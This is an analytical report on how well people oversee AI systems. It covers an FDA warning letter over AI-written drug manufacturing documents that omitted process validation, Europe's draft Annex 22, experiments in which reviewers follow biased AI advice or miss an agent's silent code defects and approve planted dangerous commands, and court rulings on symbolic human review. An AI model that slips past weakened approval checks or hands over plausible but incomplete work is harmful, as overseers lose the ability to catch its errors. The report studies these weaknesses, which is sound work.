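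ONC's first argument was that most clinical users "lack the time or technical background" to use the cards. In the proposal, it said it knew of no public evidence that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It added that the expected benefits had not appeared, that technology companies outside the certification programme did not face the same duty, and that the cost discouraged innovation. In the final rule, ONC also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The EHR Association (2026), which represents records vendors, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its statement did not mention model cards.

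Most commenters opposed this part of the proposal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some objected that ONC had the wrong readers in mind. The people who buy and approve the tool have reason to study a model's training data, even though a nurse on a night shift does not. Nonalgorithmic also points out that many tools inside records software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so the discrimination rule may be the only federal protection left. The California Department of Justice argued that removing the cards makes even that rule harder to follow, because hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex or age.

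The evidence is weak both for and against the claim that people used the model cards. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it, and a lack of published evidence does not show that nobody opened the cards. California's letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90 percent of some 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important, but people can give that answer without ever reading a model card.

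ONC's point about technical background is at least partly right, as the sepsis model shows. A card that gave Epic's AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 would have been accurate, and a compliance officer could have filed it without suspecting a problem. A technically fluent reader might have asked how Epic defined sepsis and learned that it used billing codes. This is a better reason for hospitals to have someone who can read the cards, or for ONC to make them clearer, as California suggested, than for removing them, since the few people who can interpret the information now have to negotiate for it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update.

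Local testing can replace some of what the cards provided, though a hospital usually cannot test a model before the vendor gives it access. Once it has access, it can run the model for a few months, recording the scores without showing alerts to staff, and build the table. The four health systems in the 2026 study ran the old model this way after they had switched to the new one. If a hospital did the same with a new product, its quality committee would learn how many septic patients the product misses before anyone relies on it.

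## A drug maker whose quality unit did not check its AI agents' work

A manufacturing procedure written by AI can be accurate in every line and still lack something the law requires. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, used AI agents to write the documents that governed its manufacturing. FDA investigators spent three days there in October 2025, and the agency set out their findings in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April.

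The firm told the investigators that it had used the agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, to help it comply with FDA rules. A specification sets the limits a product must meet, such as the amount of an ingredient. A procedure tells staff how to do a task, and a master production record is the template they follow for each batch. A mistake in one of these documents can affect every batch.

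### What the quality unit had to approve

The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* explains that under the US rule 21 CFR 211.22(c), a drug maker's quality unit must approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's quality. The duty is the same whether an employee, a consultant or an AI agent wrote the draft, so Purolea was free to use AI. In its warning letter, the FDA objected that the firm had not checked whether the agents' documents were accurate and met the rules. An attorney quoted by Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, said the letter does not mean the agency is against using AI.

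The quality unit had neglected other duties. It had not ensured that the firm had procedures and followed them, or that someone reviewed the batch records before products went on sale. The firm released drugs without testing them for microbes. It also relied on suppliers' certificates for its ingredients without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable, a form of vendor dependence that did not involve AI. Some of those ingredients were at high risk of contamination with a substance that has caused fatal poisonings around the world. The FDA redacted the substance's name.

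### The requirement the agent never mentioned

Purolea had also sold its drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. Testing the finished product can't replace validation, because a firm can test only a few units. Suppose uneven mixing leaves too much of an ingredient in 5 percent of the tubes of a cream. If the laboratory tests ten tubes, the chance that all ten are fine is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the firm would probably release the batch. To validate the process, the firm would sample the top, middle and bottom of the tank over several batches to find out whether it mixes the cream for long enough.

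When the investigators pointed out that validation was missing, the firm said it had not known validation was required because its AI agent "never told" it. The FDA Group concludes that the firm had let the agent both write the documents and decide whether validation was needed. Letting the agent decide was more dangerous because it left nobody at the firm who could notice a gap in the documents.

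Looking up the rule might not have made the duty to validate clear. The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.100, which requires written procedures designed to ensure that a drug has the right identity, strength, quality and purity. The section doesn't use the word "validation", and the agency explained in 2011 guidance how it derives the duty. A trained quality manager knows this, but a newcomer who read only the section would have to work it out.

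### Why an omission is harder to catch than a false statement

A false statement gives the reviewer something to check. An omission does not, as this invented procedure for a skin cream shows:

1. Weigh each ingredient and have a second person confirm the weight.
2. Heat the base to 70°C, add the other ingredients and mix for 20 minutes.
3. Cool the cream to 30°C and fill the tubes.
4. Check the weight and label of every fiftieth tube.
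5. Have the quality unit review the batch record, then release the batch.

Every step is sensible, but the procedure goes from filling the tubes to releasing the batch without a microbial test, one of the tests the FDA faulted Purolea for skipping. It also doesn't indicate whether anyone has shown that 20 minutes of mixing is enough. Most readers would notice a temperature of 700°C in step 2, and a cautious reader could look up a claim that creams never need a test for microbes, but nothing in the text prompts a reader to ask about the missing test. To notice either gap, the reviewer needs to already know what such a procedure should contain or have a list of it.

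Fluent writing probably makes the gap harder to see. Including a second person at the scales and a final review makes the document look like the work of someone who knows the subject. A human beginner who leaves out a required test often writes the rest of the document clumsily too, which warns the reader. An AI agent can leave out the same test and write the rest well, without giving the reader that warning.

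To check a draft for missing requirements, the reviewer needs a separate source, such as the FDA's guidance or a procedure from an experienced manufacturer. The agent might find its own mistake if the reviewer asks whether anything is missing, but a requirement it left out of the draft is more likely than others to be missing from its answer too.

Even a trained quality team can miss an error that isn't visible in any single document. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes such a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company used AI to classify deviations, which are incidents in which manufacturing departs from procedure. The tool proposed a risk level for each deviation, and the quality team approved the proposals one at a time. A periodic review then found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site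 as medium or low.

The company had trained the tool on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile", and when they were missing it rated incidents low or medium risk, including some that should have been rated high. Reviewers approved each rating because it looked plausible, and nobody noticed the missing high ratings until someone compared several months of results. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the mechanism is easy to believe. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

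### How far AI was to blame

Purolea also had problems that AI does not explain. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves there, a loading door opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors, and the firm sold products for shingles and genital herpes without FDA approval. The firm might well have skipped process validation even without AI. The letter mentions no injuries, and the FDA has not published the AI-written documents, so outsiders cannot tell how many errors they contained.

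The agents may still have made matters worse by giving the firm paperwork that resembled a working quality system. Without the agents, the owner might have hired a consultant who knew about validation, or carried on with no procedures.

A technically fluent person in the same job, such as a data scientist, might have missed the error, because someone can understand a language model's error patterns without having heard of process validation. An experienced drug-industry quality manager would very likely have caught it, even with no knowledge of AI. Missing knowledge was therefore a more direct cause here than at JPMorgan or Cigna, but it was knowledge of drug manufacturing and its rules, which quality staff are supposed to have.

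The case is also unusual so far. In June, NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counted the letter as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. The earlier ones concerned whether an AI product was a medical device that needed FDA oversight, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). ISPE, a society for pharmaceutical engineers, calls the letter's section on AI unprecedented in FDA enforcement.

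No similar letter has become widely known since. The summaries of two recent RAPS round-ups, *FDA warns three drugmakers for GMP issues* and *Warning letters target OOS investigations, testing violations*, cover six drug makers and list failures in testing, record-keeping and investigations, but don't mention AI. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because the FDA learned of Purolea's agents only when the firm told investigators about them. If a firm doesn't disclose its use of AI, an inspector who finds a flawed procedure may have no way of knowing that AI wrote it.

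### The FDA's remedy

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, the FDA wants an "authorized human representative" of the quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent.

This makes clear who is responsible, and a firm can no longer blame the software. But a person with the authority to approve a document may not know enough to judge it. If the people who had not heard of process validation had carefully read every page the agents wrote, they would probably have signed the same incomplete procedures, and the firm would still have had no validation.

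The FDA partly dealt with this by advising the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation and check that the corrections worked. A competent consultant would find the missing validation. But the advice covers the firm's return to compliance, and the duty to clear AI output continues after that. If the firm later asked an agent to write procedures for a new type of product, the quality unit might again not know what was missing. US rules separately require drug makers' staff to have the education, training or experience their jobs demand (21 CFR 211.25). The FDA did not cite that rule, although it fits the firm's reply about validation better than a duty to review does.

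Asa Waldstein, a compliance adviser quoted by NutraIngredients, thinks staff should be able to defend the "what and why" of a quality document. That would expose someone who signed without reading, but it is less likely to catch omissions, because a reviewer could explain every line of the cream procedure without noticing the missing test. BioPharm International (2026) lists more demanding requirements, including controlled source material, qualified review and retained evidence that someone checked the final record before use. Controlled source material helps most with omissions, because the reviewer can compare the draft with an approved document that the agent did not write.

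### Europe's draft Annex 22

European regulators have proposed more detailed rules for AI in drug manufacturing. *Annex 22* is a draft addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The European Commission published it jointly with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. The draft applies to AI in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

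The draft requires a company to set acceptance criteria (the scores a model must reach) before testing begins. An expert in the manufacturing process is responsible for these criteria and for the description of what the model should do. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to measure how well its staff do the job now.

Suppose human inspectors catch 90 of 100 cracked vials and 80 of 100 vials with particles in the liquid, while a camera system catches 98 and 74. The system finds more defects in total, 172 compared with 170, but misses more of the vials with particles. Someone who looked only at the total would accept it. The draft allows separate criteria for each type of defect, and someone who knows what particles can do to a patient would set them and reject the system.

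The test data must be independent, meaning that nobody may use them to develop or train the model. Under the draft, companies should restrict access to the data, log who opens them and record how many times the data have been used for testing. The count matters because developers who test twenty versions on the same data may pick one that did well by luck. A company too small to keep testers and developers apart must pair anyone who may have seen the test data with a colleague who has not. These rules would forbid what the ICO suspected the recruitment-tool provider of doing. When a supplier has trained and tested the model, the drug maker must also review the documentation for itself.

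The draft calls for cooperation among process experts, quality staff, data scientists and IT, all with adequate qualifications. This is a realistic way to cover the four kinds of knowledge, but it is expensive, and a firm like Purolea might have none of these people.

A company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual task. Pharmaceutical Online describes this as a trade, and Bhandari thinks monitoring the reviewer is harder than testing the model, because companies have more practice at testing software than at showing that a reviewer is consistent. Experiments on people checking AI agents support the need to measure reviewers' consistency.

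The draft's strictest provision is that generative AI, including large language models, "should not be used" in critical applications. The draft also rules out models that keep learning during use and models that can give different outputs for identical inputs. In non-critical work, a company may use generative AI if qualified and trained staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable. Purolea's use of agents could count as critical or non-critical. A master production record directly affects the product, which suggests that the ban applies, but arguably a draft record has no effect until a person approves it. Purolea would have fallen short either way, because its quality unit did not check the agents' work and even the rule for non-critical uses requires a qualified reviewer. The FDA, in its letter, asks for an authorised reviewer.

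Annex 22 is not yet in force. The consultation ended in October 2025 with about 1,300 comments, and the text was still a draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had hoped to finish the text in 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the expected date.

The restriction on generative AI may not survive. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many commenters wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on a technology. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop held in June and July 2026, confirms that the agency is reconsidering the restriction. The agency asked experts whether guardrails (automatic controls that block or flag bad output) can reliably catch invented data and wrong recommendations, how much human oversight guardrails still require,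 and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits to generative AI regardless of safeguards.

The argument for the ban is that a company cannot rely on a test of a model that may answer differently next time. This is a good reason to keep such models away from decisions about individual batches, but a weaker reason to keep them out of document drafting, where a person can review a fixed text before anyone uses it. Consistency would not have helped Purolea, because an agent that always gave the same answers could have left out process validation every time. A guardrail that compared each draft with a list of required steps could have caught the omission, if someone who knew the requirements had written the list.

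## Experiments on people who oversee AI

The FDA's remedy for Purolea and Europe's draft Annex 22 both depend on how well human reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. Experiments can measure this more directly than investigations of real failures, because researchers who choose the AI's mistakes know which ones a reviewer should have caught.

### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

The largest of these experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The HR staff chose whom to hire, and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

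The applicants were 528 real members of the public. Earlier that year, as a proxy for job performance, they had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They had also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair, knowing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers paid HR staff according to how many sums one of their hires had solved, and bankers according to how much one of their borrowers had repaid.

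One group of 460 professionals chose between applicants without AI. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both AI groups could see how much weight the AI gave each characteristic, and plus and minus signs showed how each one affected an applicant's grade, so people using the generic AI could see its bias in every pair.

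Participants were still just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if they had ignored the grades.

This weak influence still changed whom participants chose. Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

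A hypothetical example shows how such light reliance can reverse an outcome. Suppose reviewers choose between a man and an equally good woman 1,000 times, and without AI they pick the woman 520 times. An AI then recommends the man every time. If reviewers follow it in one choice out of ten and otherwise decide as before, they pick the woman 468 times. They override the AI 47 percent of the time, which looks like vigorous oversight, but the women's small advantage has become a larger disadvantage.

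Always following either AI would have earned most participants significantly more than their own choices did, so someone who followed the generic AI may have noticed the discrimination and preferred the money. The experiment had no group that used the discriminatory AI without a warning, so disclosure and explanation may have reduced discrimination even though they did not prevent it.

Each model was a simple random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, trained on the 528 applicants. The generic models were about 91 percent accurate and the fair ones about 85 percent, but the researchers had no separate test data and acknowledge that they may have overestimated how well the models would generalise. People might rely more on a modern system that generates fluent justifications for its choices.

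Interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals suggest why knowing about the bias changed so little. They saw their job as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether earlier AI-supported decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent 1,411 people, but they mostly described a shortage of guidance, feedback and willingness to object, which more technical training would not supply.

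### Hiring advice that favoured one race

Participants in an American experiment followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people recruited online a job description, five résumés and four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants therefore had to pick two candidates of one race and one of the other.

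The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. Each participant first did a round without advice. Three more rounds followed in random order, one with neutral advice, one with moderately biased advice and one with severely biased advice. The moderate bias imitated what the team had measured in three real language models. The severe version recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, the results were as follows:

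| Advice | AI recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Part of this agreement comes from the experiment's design. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate, and it gave tired participants an easy way to break a tie. Nobody had warned them about bias, and their pay did not depend on their choice. But real recruiters also face near-ties and short deadlines, so the situation is plausible.

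Only one intervention seemed to reduce the effect. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily a person links race with status. Many workplaces use such tests in bias training. Taking the test first shifted choices by about 13 percent towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the shift may be due to chance.

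Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in recruitment made a detectable difference. Familiarity meant only having heard or read about such tools, which is far less than technical fluency. Distrust gave limited protection. Participants who rated the advice as poor were still 44.6 percent less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI was severely biased against those candidates.

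A participant could notice the severe bias from a single set of recommendations. The moderate bias was almost impossible to notice, because each participant saw it for only one vacancy, where it could look exactly like neutral advice. Someone who counted the results of 100 vacancies would find about 75 shortlists leaning towards White candidates. They would need access to the results, but no knowledge of language models.

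### Explanations that discourage checking

The Joint Research Centre's participants saw explanations as weights and signs. Language models can instead write a paragraph of reasons, which many companies see as a safeguard. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, September 2026) reported on research in which 228 evaluators deferred more to an AI that explained itself.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which evaluators screened 48 proposals from a global competition for ideas to make health care fairer. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025). One group worked alone, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation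 with a written rationale.

Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19 percent more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales increased agreement further but didn't improve decisions compared with recommendations alone. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that the rationales led people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

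The versions differ on how much harm the rationales did. In the 2025 paper, both AI groups outperformed the people working alone. In the newer version that Wright describes, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The researchers attribute this to evaluators reading the rationale instead of checking the proposal, so that they made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice. Both versions support the claim that adding rationales did not improve decisions, but only the newer one suggests that rationales cancelled out the benefit of the advice. The researchers judged decisions against an independent expert panel's verdict. Experts can disagree about an untested idea, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable judgments.

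Explanations can also prompt people to override an AI for a poor reason. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which participants read short biographies and checked an AI's guess about whether each person was a teacher or a professor. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted gender-related words such as "she", but their decisions were no better or fairer. The words a model relies on don't reliably show whether its answer is right.

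In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI that predicted defaults. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants overrode its profit-maximising advice more often. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, apparently because they didn't want to know whether the AI was discriminating. This avoidance faded when the researchers presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. Loan reviewers whose pay depends on repayment could therefore choose not to read even excellent explanations.

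### Reviewers who overrule good advice

Overseers can also intervene too much. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes fact-checkers who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI's confidence was very high, they did worse than the AI would have alone, because they sometimes overrode it even when its confidence was 95 percent.

If the AI is right about 95 of 100 such statements, a fact-checker who overrides it ten times must catch all five errors to match its score, because the other five overrides turn right answers into wrong ones. Choosing the ten at random would leave 86 statements right on average.

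Hiring managers may make the same mistake. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites research on 15 service-sector firms in which managers who more often overrode a job test tended to hire worse employees. The review cautions that reducing human discretion is not better everywhere. Still, these findings make the override rate a bad target, because a company that praised its reviewers for each override would get more overrides, including wrong ones.

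### Checking code written by an AI agent

Reviewing an agent's work differs from reviewing a recommendation because the work is already finished and often comes with signs that it succeeded. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had an error that made the visible checks fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

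In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. A participant who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would see a balance of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the error.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, such as reading the code or asking the agent to review it. They usually missed a defect because their check was too general to expose it or because they misread the result.

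| Step reached in tasks with a silent defect | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did an extra check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

Participants ran extra checks in more than nine tasks out of ten in both rounds, so an employer who looked only at the activity log would see little difference between the rounds. The rounds differed in how well participants chose and interpreted those checks. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and one participant said that learning of a failure led to more thorough checking. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Confidence on tasks with silent defects barely changed, from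 4.17 to 4.09.

Visible failures worked well as a warning, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people had tasks in that second order, so the result is tentative. If it holds, it is a problem for oversight of reliable systems, where many correct outputs separate one error from the next.

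Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, or they may have spent it on the repair. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish good reviewers from poor ones, so a company could not use these sensors to measure its staff's attention.

### Approving an agent's requests

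Some agents ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. As with the insurers' doctors, the approval rate alone shows little about how carefully people review requests, because most requests are safe.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command (a planted test case). Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth request.

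The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user, but they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic check to replace the requests. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, but the company did not report how many safe commands it would have blocked in the experiment. Even so, the testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent is so low that correcting for a moderate bias in the test would still not justify constant approval requests.

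Many users had already stopped reading them. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had set rules that in practice let the agent run almost any command without asking. A company could require human approval without knowing that its programmers had switched it off.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those the agent proposed before starting work. They may have rejected many because they wanted something different, so the figure does not measure errors caught. But it shows that people who approve nearly every command will object to other things. A plan arrives less often and concerns what the user wants, while a permission request interrupts the work with a line of code.

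Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, uses the term "steering" for control exercised before an agent starts work, including setting its task, limits and permissions. The primer also covers watching an agent as it works and reconstructing afterwards what it did, and describes all three as necessary but limited. Steering probably suits compliance officers best, because they can forbid an agent to access customer records without being able to read the commands it would use.

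### Does technical knowledge help?

The best evidence that technical skill helps people oversee AI comes from the coding experiment. Beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The link was statistically significant, but only narrowly. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Experience of using AI agents had no detectable effect, so regular use may not teach people to tell when an agent has failed.

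Python skill is an ambiguous measure of the technical fluency a compliance officer needs. When the AI writes code, a programmer has both the technical skill to test the system and the subject-matter knowledge to judge its output. In a bank or hospital, different people usually have the skill and the knowledge, so the experiment cannot show whether a compliance officer who learned programming would get better at spotting an unfair loan refusal.

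Evidence from medicine suggests that subject-matter knowledge can by itself protect people from misleading AI explanations. In a study of skin conditions published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, researchers deliberately gave participants some low-quality AI explanations. According to Digital Health Insights, these often made people more confident in a wrong answer, but trained clinicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgment. Expertise did not give the same protection in the innovation competition, where *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) found that the AI's rationales influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise. An evaluator judging whether an idea is promising has less to check an explanation against than a clinician who can see the rash. Medical expertise is not always enough either,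 since wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in Germany that come close to a direct comparison of technical and non-technical overseers. Two groups of computer science students and two groups of psychologists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Each group of three had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

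All four groups began by regrading the tests. They soon found this slow and frustrating, and one of the psychologists blamed "old habits" from marking exams. On reflection, both the psychology and computer science groups preferred to focus on cases where they expected the AI to do badly, such as unusual answers and tests with full marks or none. Both also wanted to know how confident or accurate the AI was and how it reached its grades. Studying computer science evidently had not taught people to oversee a system instead of redoing its work.

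The workshops do not show who was better at finding errors, because the researchers did not report how many each group caught. The groups also differed in other ways. The computer scientists were 20 to 23 years old and checked programming answers, while the psychologists were 28 to 32, mostly doctoral students, and checked psychology answers. With 12 participants in total, even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret.

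None of these experiments randomly assigned people to technical training and then counted the errors they caught, so skilled reviewers may do better because they are more careful or more interested in the work. Nearly all the experiments also tested people who check one output at a time. A compliance officer often has to judge a system from reports on thousands of cases, where knowledge of error statistics should matter most.

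*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends that experiments on human review measure decision time, correction rates and the severity of errors. It treats review as weak evidence of safety unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. A trial could give one group of compliance officers a day's training in error rates, a second group twice as long to review the same reports, and a third neither. If the second group found as many faults as the first, companies would have less reason to blame missed faults on officers' lack of technical knowledge and more reason to reduce their workload.

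## What the law requires of a human overseer

Courts and regulators already have to decide whether a human reviewer was competent and carried out a meaningful review, without such trials to guide them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did so on 4 April 2023, in a case brought by four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud.

### What Uber's risk staff did

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* sets out the two-stage process that Uber described. First, software called ERAF looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they were to examine other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information, and to confirm or rule out fraud. Uber told the drivers that its decision was final, and only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done.

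The court found that human involvement in the decisions about three of the drivers was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Uber's risk team worked remotely from Krakow, Poland, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Uber did not make clear how its staff had influenced the decisions or what qualifications or knowledge they had. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to before deciding whether to close their accounts.

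The fourth driver lost this part of the case. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible.

The court found that Uber had failed to show that its risk staff were competent or had done a real review, but it did not find that they were incompetent. Uber could have used records as evidence. For example, records showing that the team cleared 150 of every 1,000 drivers whom ERAF flagged would have established that the staff could change the outcome, though not that they had cleared the right drivers. An interview is also useful evidence, and a compliance officer with no technical training can insist on one. But a reviewer who does not know why the software flagged a driver may still follow the software after the interview.

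Uber said the court had failed to recognise its "robust processes", and that a lower court had earlier accepted that people made these decisions. EU Law Analysis (2021) confirms that the earlier case also depended mostly on whether the decisions were fully automated. Two courts therefore disagreed about the same team, which suggests that companies could not easily predict how much human involvement was enough. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that in October 2023 Uber incurred €584,000 in penalty payments for not complying with the appeal ruling.

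### Why a symbolic review breaks the GDPR

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing one's work on a platform counts as such an effect. The article allows exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the company generally has to let them obtain human review, give their own account and contest the decision.

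A decision with real human involvement falls outside Article 22, so a company can gain a lot by placing an employee between the software and the customer. European data protection authorities have issued guidelines to prevent the employee's involvement from becoming a formality. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the person who intervenes must be authorised and competent to change the decision. The employee's competence therefore affects whether Article 22 applies.

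Human involvement in a decision can also affect what a person may find out about it. The Amsterdam court held that the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human makes. He prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for such information although the decision was not fully automated. On the Dutch reading, a driver has a weaker right to learn how ERAF works if a human properly reviewed the case than if the human merely approved the system's output.

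In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, traces the fine to a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The fine covers accounts that Uber blocked temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human review, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

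In imposing the fine, the regulator treated a temporary block as a significant decision in its own right, so a careful review before permanent closure comes too late for the earlier block. The fine does not clarify how competent a reviewer must be, because the regulator found no reviewers.

### California's three conditions

California's privacy rules set a test for who counts as a real human reviewer. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and companies must meet the requirements for automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Those requirements apply when a business uses technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making to make a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them or lend them money.

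Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output "without human involvement". As Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* sets out, human involvement counts only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

1. The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. The reviewer analyses the output and any other information that is relevant to making or changing the decision.
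3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

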